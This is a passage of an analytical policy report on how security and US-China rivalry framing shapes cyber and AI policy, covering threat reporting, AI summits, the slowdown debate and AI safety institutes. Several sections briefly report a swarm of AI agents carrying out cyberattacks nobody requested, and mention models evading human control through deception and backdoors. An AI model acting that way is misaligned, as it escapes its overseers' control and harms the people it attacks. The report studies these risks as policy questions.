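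Five company reports described Tropic Trooper, a group that had attacked Tibetan activists, but none mentioned civil society. One listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among its technical evidence without commenting on it. Another quoted Citizen Lab's research on the group, so its writers probably knew about the Tibetan victims.

Companies also concentrated on America's rivals in their reports. When they named the government behind an attack on civil society, they blamed China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centers attributed six operations to those three countries and at least 11 to other governments, including those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The state-competition frame could explain the companies' focus, but companies that sell mainly to North American customers would also be expected to write about the enemies those customers fear.

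Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledged that their data did not allow a causal analysis and that independent centers, like companies, choose their cases. One of them, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, which produced much of the independent work, so he also has an interest in showing that companies miss things. The study did not find that coverage of attacks on civil society had declined from an earlier, higher level. Its evidence is much stronger for the neglect of these attacks than for their displacement by other threats.

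*The CTI Echo Chamber* (2026) compiled a larger dataset of 12,723 records from 1,626 sources of threat reports over two decades, and also found that reporting is heavily skewed. Some companies do help civil society groups. Cloudflare, which protects websites, reported that nearly 10 percent of the emails it processed for such groups contained possible phishing material, which is designed to trick people into giving up passwords. It found malicious email more common among these groups than among its other customers. However, groups that seek its protection may face more attacks than most civil society groups.

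This neglect may also have hurt the United States. Many scholars and officials expected attacks on infrastructure or large-scale spying, and Russia's campaign in the 2016 election surprised them. Its hackers stole emails from political organizations, and its propagandists tried to deepen divisions among voters. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that biased reporting had left experts with the wrong picture of the threat. That is plausible, but experts can be surprised for other reasons. At least one company had also noted in 2014 that the Russian hacking group APT28 was targeting journalists.

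### Fraud and the people who investigate it

Ordinary fraud victims are a much larger group. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, a third more than in 2023. Investment scams accounted for more than $6.5 billion, and people over 60 lost nearly $4.9 billion. True losses are higher because many victims never report the crime. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1 percent of malicious cyber incidents led to an arrest.

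Critics link these losses to the talk of cyberwar. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that warnings of collapse distract from ransomware, growing crime and the uneven adoption of basic protections. But it does not measure this distraction, and rising losses are not a measure of it either, because they could also come from cryptocurrency, which makes stolen money easier to move, or from criminals working in countries that will not arrest them. To show crowding out, a researcher would need evidence that investigators or funds had moved from fraud to other cyber work, similar to the staff records that document the FBI's move to counterterrorism.

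The "cyber" label may have helped some fraud investigations. The FBI's 2002 priorities put cyberattacks and high-technology crime third, well above white-collar crime. An agent who labeled an online fraud a cybercrime could therefore claim a higher priority for it than for the same fraud committed by mail.

The FBI has also used the contest with China to ask for more cyber staff. In 2023, while defending a budget request, its director, Christopher Wray, told Congress that even if the bureau assigned all its cyber personnel to China, Chinese hackers would outnumber them by at least 50 to 1. He meant the comparison to alarm, but some of the agents he hoped to hire could also have worked on ransomware or fraud.

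### When the warnings came true

Later evidence has weakened some of the skeptics' claims. Clarke and Knake had written that China and other countries had hidden "logic bombs", programs that could later cause damage, in American infrastructure. Brito and Watkins called this speculation. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that hackers working for the Chinese government, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and in some cases had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, since the networks had little value for ordinary spying.

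Stanley wrote in 2012 that nobody had ever carried out the kind of cyberattack described in cyberwar scenarios. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The outage was far less severe than the deadly disasters in those scenarios, but it showed that attackers could shut down part of a power grid.

Clarke and Knake were also partly wrong. Volt Typhoon mostly used tools already present on the networks it entered, and the agencies did not report logic bombs planted across the country. No cyberattack has killed thousands of Americans. Chatham House observes that cyberattacks during Russia's war on Ukraine disrupted power and communications but did not cause the total collapse some had feared, and that conventional weapons have remained the main means of fighting. In 2010, Schneier wrote that the risk of cyberwar was no greater than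 that of a ground invasion. Russia has since used both against Ukraine, and the invasion has done far more harm.

Brito and Watkins were right to ask for evidence that the public could check. They accepted Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as a real threat because outside experts had examined its code. But the intrusions could have been real despite the lack of public evidence in 2011, and officials who had seen classified evidence may have had good reasons for concern. If so, the danger justified some of the attention that critics blamed on exaggeration.

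Volt Typhoon also shows how closely national security can depend on ordinary users. The hackers hid their activity by passing it through hundreds of outdated routers in American homes and small offices, many of which no longer received security updates. Helping people replace old routers would have protected them from thieves and made it harder for China to reach a water company unnoticed, so even a government that thought only about military attacks would have had a reason to help.

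### Issues that join the frame

These histories have no good comparison, because nobody can observe American privacy politics in 2001 without the attacks, or a similar country whose officials never spoke of cyberwar. Critics usually begin with a harm and then look for the priority that might have caused it. That method can suggest a mechanism, such as the NSA's reason to keep a flaw secret, but it can't establish how often the frame crowds out other risks or how large the effect is. It also tends to miss problems that got more attention because somebody called them security threats.

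*Cybersecurity Mission Creep*, a 2026 law article, describes policymakers presenting misinformation, children's use of social media, antitrust rules and sex trafficking as matters of cybersecurity, according to the abstract Schneier (2026) posted in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*. People previously considered these issues important but not existential. Connecting them to cybersecurity makes them more urgent and can justify exceptional measures.

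These issues gain priority by joining the dominant frame, which is the reverse of crowding out. The article objects to how officials then handle them. Security starts to override other considerations, disputes come to depend on trump-card arguments such as First Amendment challenges, and officials defer to supposed specialists and their solutions. This makes it harder for the public to see who made a decision and why. For example, a parent worried about a child's social life may want advice or better design, but a security frame favors finding and blocking a threat.

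The article's examples from criminal and civil law can show that relabeling happens, but not how often it changes the outcome. Legislators might have passed harsh laws on sex trafficking without any talk of cybersecurity. Some advocates may also prefer a distorted response to no response at all, especially after years of failing to get an issue onto the agenda.

Congress eventually treated privacy as a national security issue too. In April 2024, it barred data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies they control. The ban, which the FTC enforces, covers health records, precise locations and private messages. It does not stop brokers from selling the same data to other buyers in the United States.

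## Speeches, hearings and lobbying: the China argument in AI policy

American officials and companies argue about AI mostly in public, so researchers can count how often they mention China, ethics or safety. These counts show what people chose to emphasize, but not what they believed or would have done if China had no AI industry. They are more useful alongside a record of who asked for which rules and whether they got them.

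### Ethics and competition in early documents

Daniel Schiff, one of the two political scientists who emailed state legislators about AI, has also studied how federal officials discuss it. For *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 strategy documents that the government published between 2016 and 2020 and collected on its AI website. He labeled more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions and frames they contained. The frames included innovation, which presents AI as a source of economic growth; ethics, which covers matters such as bias and human rights; and geopolitics, which covers rivalry between countries. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used keyword lists to find similar frames in 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from 2017 through 2019.

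| Frame | Documents that use it (of 63) | Documents in which it is the most common frame | Congressional tweets that use it (of 1,477) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 59 | 40 | 417 |
| Ethics | 57 | 12 | 413 |
| Geopolitical competition | 37 | 4 | 187 |

Officials mentioned ethics in nearly every document, but they tended to raise it in introductions and mission statements and seldom proposed measures to address it. Fairness and bias came up in 41 documents, but together with inequality, human rights and similar concerns they made up only about 16 percent of the problems Schiff labeled. More than half of the proposed solutions called for cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, better access to data, and training for workers. The documents hardly mentioned scandals such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

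China was probably not the main cause of this apparent crowding out. Geopolitics was the most common frame in only four documents, so if anything pushed ethics aside in these years, it was the hope of economic growth. Schiff suggests other explanations too. Some ethical proposals went further than American policymakers would accept, and officials did not know how to write technical standards for other proposals. Agencies also interpreted ethics in terms of their existing duties, so a road safety agency might address the safety of self-driving cars but not inequality.

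Some military and intelligence agencies were unusually active on ethics, and the Air Force warned that AI "is not the solution to every problem". This evidence doesn't fit the view that security institutions simply push ethics aside. But Schiff did all the labeling himself and covered mainly the executive branch, and his documents end in 2020.

The tweets are even harder to reconcile with crowding out. Between 2017 and 2019, the competition frame grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter, while the ethics frame grew from almost none to about half and overtook the innovation frame. Members of Congress were discovering AI, and they took up both concerns together. Attention to ethics might have grown even faster without the talk of competition.

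Schiff also tested whether Congress followed the public. In weeks when public tweeting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 22 percent more AI tweets. For tweets about competition, the increase was under 4 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen to military and foreign policy experts about competition rather than to the public. The correlation does not show who influenced whom, and people who tweet about AI are not typical of the public.

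### The language of threats and risks

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and the *New York Times*. It distinguishes two ways of treating AI as a security matter. Threat language is used to name an adversary and call for urgent, exceptional measures, while risk language is used to describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions and regular oversight. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

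Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly about risk. Of the labels the researchers gave it, 20.3 percent were "regulation" and 1.6 percent were "militarization". For a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, 3.3 percent were "regulation" and 10.7 percent were "militarization". That report mentioned China 696 times.

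That contrast reflects the two bodies' different jobs more than it shows crowding out. Congress had asked the commission about national security, so its members wrote about armies and rivals. The researchers also chose government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which helps explain why "security" was their most frequent code. Testing for crowding out would require following the same kind of document over time to see whether other risks disappeared as China became more prominent. The researchers noticed that most threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most risk-based ones from Biden's, but they called this inconclusive.

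Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of security fears on AI safety depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it defines the threat and what measures it takes. A government that fears AI-designed biological weapons might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect people everywhere. One that fears Chinese theft may require companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, which would also keep the weights from terrorists. But if concern about China makes a government intent on winning a race, it may take fewer precautions and find it harder to reach agreements.

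### From the Senate to Paris

Two Senate hearings show how the argument changed after ChatGPT. In May 2023, at a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on "rules for artificial intelligence", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

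Two hearings are too few to establish a trend. Democrats chaired the first and Republicans the second, and one would expect a commerce committee to talk more about industry. The change in Altman's testimony is better evidence because the witness was the same, although he may have changed his mind about the technology, his company's interests or what the committee wanted to hear.

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new priority at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but that "focus matters" and the focus should be on opportunity. Few officials have said so directly that attention to one issue has to come at the expense of another.

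Vance warned his audience against cheap technology from authoritarian governments, an obvious reference to China, but he also gave other reasons. He said that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules that protect them from competitors, and that governments should not use AI to censor people. Someone who accepted only these three arguments could have given much the same speech without mentioning a foreign rival.

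### Company requests and the AI Action Plan

That winter the White House asked for advice on a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also wanted the legal right to train models on copyrighted works, and warned that if Chinese developers could use those works and American developers could not, the race was "effectively over". Google wrote that policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to AI's risks, and it too sought federal law that would override state AI laws. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the competition with China to argue for government testing of powerful models, stricter controls on chip exports and better security at AI companies.

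The companies agreed that China was the rival but drew different conclusions about rules. Their requests usually matched their interests. Copyright holders were suing OpenAI, and a ruling in the company's favor would have been worth a great deal regardless of competition with China. Anthropic did not sell chips, so export controls did little harm to its business and slowed some of its competitors. But an argument that helps a company can still be correct. Rules on testing would also have applied to Anthropic's own models.

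The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Its more than 90 proposed actions include having agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and having the federal standards agency remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks.

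The plan still called for research on how AI models work internally and how to control them, tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and help for courts dealing with deepfakes. It also proposed studying AI's effects on jobs. A document about beating China therefore kept misuse and loss of control while dropping some harms from ordinary use, as one would expect if a security frame crowded out the risks that fit it worst. But the administration justified the deletions mainly as a defense of free speech and objectivity, and conservatives had objected to diversity programs long before they worried about Chinese AI.

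### The campaign against state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz said that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents wanted to protect children, consumers and musicians whose voices AI could imitate. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

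The vote makes the defeat look bigger than it was, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But even with backing from the White House and much of the industry, the China argument didn't persuade enough senators. Opponents were worried about other risks that a state law could address and that voters already understood.

Supporters continued their campaign that summer, when AI investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend. It promised to oppose policies that would let China gain superiority in AI. After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order in December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy. Days later, New York's governor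 still signed a law on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics called the signers naive about China, suspected them of trying to shape regulation in their employers' favor, and asked why the companies did not slow down themselves. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a report from the same month that recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

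The debate reached the president in September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

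Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and that the United States would not have to give up its lead under a coordinated plan.

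Trump answered the next day from his golf resort in Ireland. "We're leading China in AI", he said, adding that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins." House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", and that companies should take the lead on safety. Both remarks appear in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). In the following days Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*), and called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefited China.

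Johnson was also arguing against a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. But Johnson's objection does apply to part of the plan, because Chinese developers could catch up if companies in democracies slowed down before China agreed to anything. Amodei had made the same objection in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped or slowed, and that he could not see how to persuade them otherwise.

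David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied with an argument that did not depend on China. He told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, without waiting for anyone's permission. He also questioned their motives, because a damaging cyberattack could expose their companies to huge lawsuits. Sacks had a point about permission, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

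Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized the proposal from the opposite side. He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he did not want the industry to regulate itself. He also pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. A company in the lead could benefit from an agreement that slows everyone.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that the president refused to slow AI development because he saw it as a contest with China, and that Congress was divided and inactive. Trump also justified his refusal by saying the warnings about AI were exaggerated. An official who thinks a danger is small has little reason to slow down for it, even without a rival.

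### Chinese versions of the argument

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy of containment. So critics in each country thought a slowdown would help the other.

They may have had different slowdowns in mind. A slowdown by American companies alone would help China, while a slowdown by both countries, with the United States still restricting China's supply of advanced chips, would tend to preserve the American lead. Amodei supports those restrictions, so the Chinese suspicion has some basis even if his concern about safety is sincere. An agreement that both governments could regard as fair would need to address which country is ahead as well as the danger.

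Chinese officials also present their country as the more cooperative power. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, three days after the White House released its plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. On a visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). Afterward, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

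Such statements may reflect real concern about safety, but they also serve a country that wants access to American chips and influence over international rules. They should get the same scrutiny as American companies' submissions.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Less than two weeks after Trump dismissed the slowdown, his government agreed to talk with China about AI safety. Xi's state visit ran from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

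Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still uses the term "AI" in its list.

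On November 11 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a dinner in New York that the United States and China should put their shared goals above their competing interests. He said the United States wanted the two countries to set up ways to notify each other about AI risks and to compare standards for testing large models, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Eight days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Washington had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting.

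A communication channel is a small step, since it reduces risk only if officials use it promptly and honestly, and an agreement to establish guardrails still has to be carried out. But these steps weaken the claim that the state-competition frame leaves no room for shared dangers, because the two governments discussed accidents in the same month that they competed over chips. Sears found that great powers tend to neglect a common danger when each is preoccupied with its rival, and it is too early to say whether AI will be an exception.

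Domestic policy also moved a little. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He now called for a law that would include risk assessments, independent testing and audits, and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still insisted that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

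### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government also used the language of national security against Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude, its AI model, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise military systems.

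Two courts reached different results on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

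The government has a serious argument. A commander cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might alter or restrict during an operation, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what the military may lawfully do. Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons are also serious, and both dangers could exist without a foreign rival.

In this case a security frame drew attention away from other risks, and it also led the government to treat a company's attempt to limit those risks as a threat. Other companies may hesitate to ask for similar limits, though the rulings do not show whether any has. The case is weaker evidence about the state-competition frame, because the dispute was over who controls a military supplier, and Anthropic has long supported strict controls on chip exports to China.

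### Arguments against the race and for it

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, calls the dominant policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Officials give up safety rules because they believe speed will make their country secure, and weak rules come to look necessary for survival. Abiri thinks this is a bad trade because a lead in AI doesn't last. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, while the dangers of unregulated AI, such as easier access to biological weapons, remain.

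A defender of the China argument could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because if the gap is small, even a short delay could end the United States' lead. Abiri's argument supports keeping rules that take companies little time, such as incident reporting, better than it supports requiring a long review before every release.

Engineers judge nuclear plants and military systems against limits on risk that society settled on over decades. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI companies and some safety groups have replaced such limits with looser ones of their own and justified them by pointing to an arms race. Armed forces then adopt unreliable systems, they say, which leaves the country less secure.

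In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence for the race Americans describe, in which China is making a national effort to reach superintelligence first and gain lasting dominance. Talk of such a race could help cause one, because Chinese leaders may respond to what American leaders say. His argument may need revision, since a government can change its plans or hide them.

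The best argument for the state-competition frame is that a rival's lead can itself be a safety risk. If a less careful government or company builds the most powerful system first, careful developers elsewhere cannot make that system safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would also give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, time it would not have in a close race.

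This argument assumes that the leader will use some of its lead to work on safety. In September 2026 Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down. A government that always wants a larger lead will never be comfortable with the one it has. Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that Trump did not accept that the danger was serious, and that a president who did might act differently.

Defenders also say that security arguments win support for safety measures that would otherwise fail. This fits the fact that a plan that dropped misinformation and diversity still included testing for weapons risks. Chip policy has been less consistent. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of one AI chip to China in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it said it would allow a more powerful one. Officials argued that Chinese companies would otherwise learn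 to rely on Chinese chips, so concern about China could justify selling chips to China as well as withholding them.

A third group thinks regulation can help a country compete. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development proposed making trustworthiness a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". On this view, well-tested products will attract more customers, much as a good safety record helps an airline.

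The weakness of this view is that competition rewards only the kinds of safety that buyers notice. Schiff found that officials often valued trust because it would persuade people to adopt AI. A hospital will avoid a system known to give wrong diagnoses, but when a lender's model unfairly rejects an applicant, that person isn't the lender's customer and may never learn why.

### Belief, lobbying and excuses

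Someone who says a safety rule would help China may sincerely fear China, may be lobbying for a company, or may dislike the rule for another reason and use China as an excuse. These motives can coexist, and a speech sounds much the same whichever is strongest.

Lobbying is easier to document than speeches or hearings. A company's submission to the government records what it asked for, and its lawsuits and sales help explain why. The submission doesn't show whether the request influenced policy. The White House plan and the industry's comments shared several positions, but officials may have held those positions before they read the comments.

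An argument may be an excuse if the policy came before it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order on AI on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and that passage does not mention China. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the platform suggests that he would have done so without the China argument. Later statements about China may still be sincere, but critics should not blame the state-competition frame for every rule the administration removed.

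The best sign that people sincerely hold a belief is that they act on it even when doing so hurts them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That decision is better evidence of concern about China than an essay, though it may also have won the company political support in Washington. Amodei's change of mind between January and September is harder to interpret. He attributed it to faster progress and the attacks by OpenAI's agents, but Anthropic's commercial position had also improved over those months.

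Even a sincere argument crowds out a safety measure only if it changes a decision. The clearest example is Trump's cancellation of an order on testing AI models. He canceled it just before signing, citing the American lead over China, and then replaced it with a weaker one. He may have had other reasons, including pressure from companies. But officials had already drafted the stronger order and scheduled the signing, so it is unusually easy to see what would otherwise have happened.

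## Mandates, staff and budgets of government AI safety bodies

If Trump had signed the stronger order on testing AI models, much of the work would probably have gone to a small office in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards, opened it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

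Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in the same month as the United States and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both governments published what they wanted these bodies to do before and after the change, so readers can compare the two lists and check them against funding, staff and published work.

### The American mandate

The American institute grew out of Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report on their most powerful models, defined partly by whether they might help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Loss of control was among the government's stated concerns when the institute opened. In May 2024, NIST published a strategy for the institute based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands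 its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also wanted to develop watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it.

The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the renamed center's tasks. The center would continue to help write voluntary security standards, make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its tasks concerning rivals included comparing American and "adversary" AI systems, assessing the state of international competition, and looking for backdoors (hidden ways to control or break into a system) in adversaries' models. The center would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and work for American dominance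 of international AI standards.

An official who took the word "demonstrable" literally in 2025 would have had a reason to put off work on loss of control. A tester can show that a model helps a novice attack a computer network, but it was much harder then to show that a future model might escape its developers' control. However, the three risks are only examples, and the wording does not rule out others. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 also made loss of control far easier to demonstrate, so the center could now study it without a change to its mandate.

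The statement's only reference to AI systems acting deceptively is to "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' models. An American model that deceived its own developer would not fit that description.

NIST began changing its language before the center was renamed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's research partners. NIST also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content from the agreement, and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias" and strengthen America's position in AI.

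### The British change of name

The British government gave its AI Safety Institute an unusually broad job. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early testing: help that AI might give to criminals, hackers and weapons makers; harm to society, including biased output, discrimination, loss of privacy, psychological effects and damage to democracy; the strength of the safeguards built into AI systems; and loss of control. The launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, described a range of risks from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely".

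Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at a security conference in Munich on February 14, 2025, that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks that mattered, and did not mention loss of human control over AI. It also announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

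Ten days later Kyle did mention it, writing to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this (Kyle, 2025). A ministerial statement published the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), used almost the same words.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change and that the new name reflected priorities it had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which included bias in one of the four areas, or with the case study on measuring bias in AI models that the institute published in early 2024. But the claim fits the institute's practice better than its mandate. The first detailed test results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability of models to act on their own, and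 how easily users could get around safeguards.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the press he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the scope of its AI institute. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for such harms. Kyle told the committee chair that his department was handling bias elsewhere, through work on checking AI systems and a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government had launched that competition in October 2023, before its AI institute opened, so it was not a replacement for the work the institute gave up. Its funding of up to £400,000 was also tiny compared with the institute's budget.

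The table compares the earlier aims with those of 2025.

| Subject | United States, June 2025 | Britain, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Security of AI systems and their safeguards | Kept | Kept |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Given a new team |
| Rival countries' models | Added | Not singled out; all models to be tested |
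| Foreign regulation of national companies | Added | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped from research agreements | Ruled out as a focus |
| Labeling of AI-generated content | Dropped from research agreements | Not named |
| Privacy and psychological harm | Not named | No longer named |
| Loss of control | In the 2023 order, not named in 2025 | Missing from the announcement, included in Kyle's letter |

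Britain explicitly excluded work on bias, whereas the American center's new mandate only omitted loss of control. Staff with enough time and money can usually work on a subject their mandate doesn't mention, but they would find it much harder to justify work that a minister has publicly excluded.

### Budgets and leadership

The change of mandate did not reduce the American center's budget. Congress provided up to $10 million for the Safety Institute in fiscal year 2024, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports the same amount for its successor in 2026. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's funding at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year.

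Both parties in Congress seem willing to give the center more money. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law, authorize $20 million a year through 2032, and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, said that amount was too little for the center's duties under the bill. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. At $20 million, its budget would be a quarter of its British counterpart's. Even if the bill passed, Congress would have to provide the money separately.

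Leadership has been a bigger problem for the center. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Trump also named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate government efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

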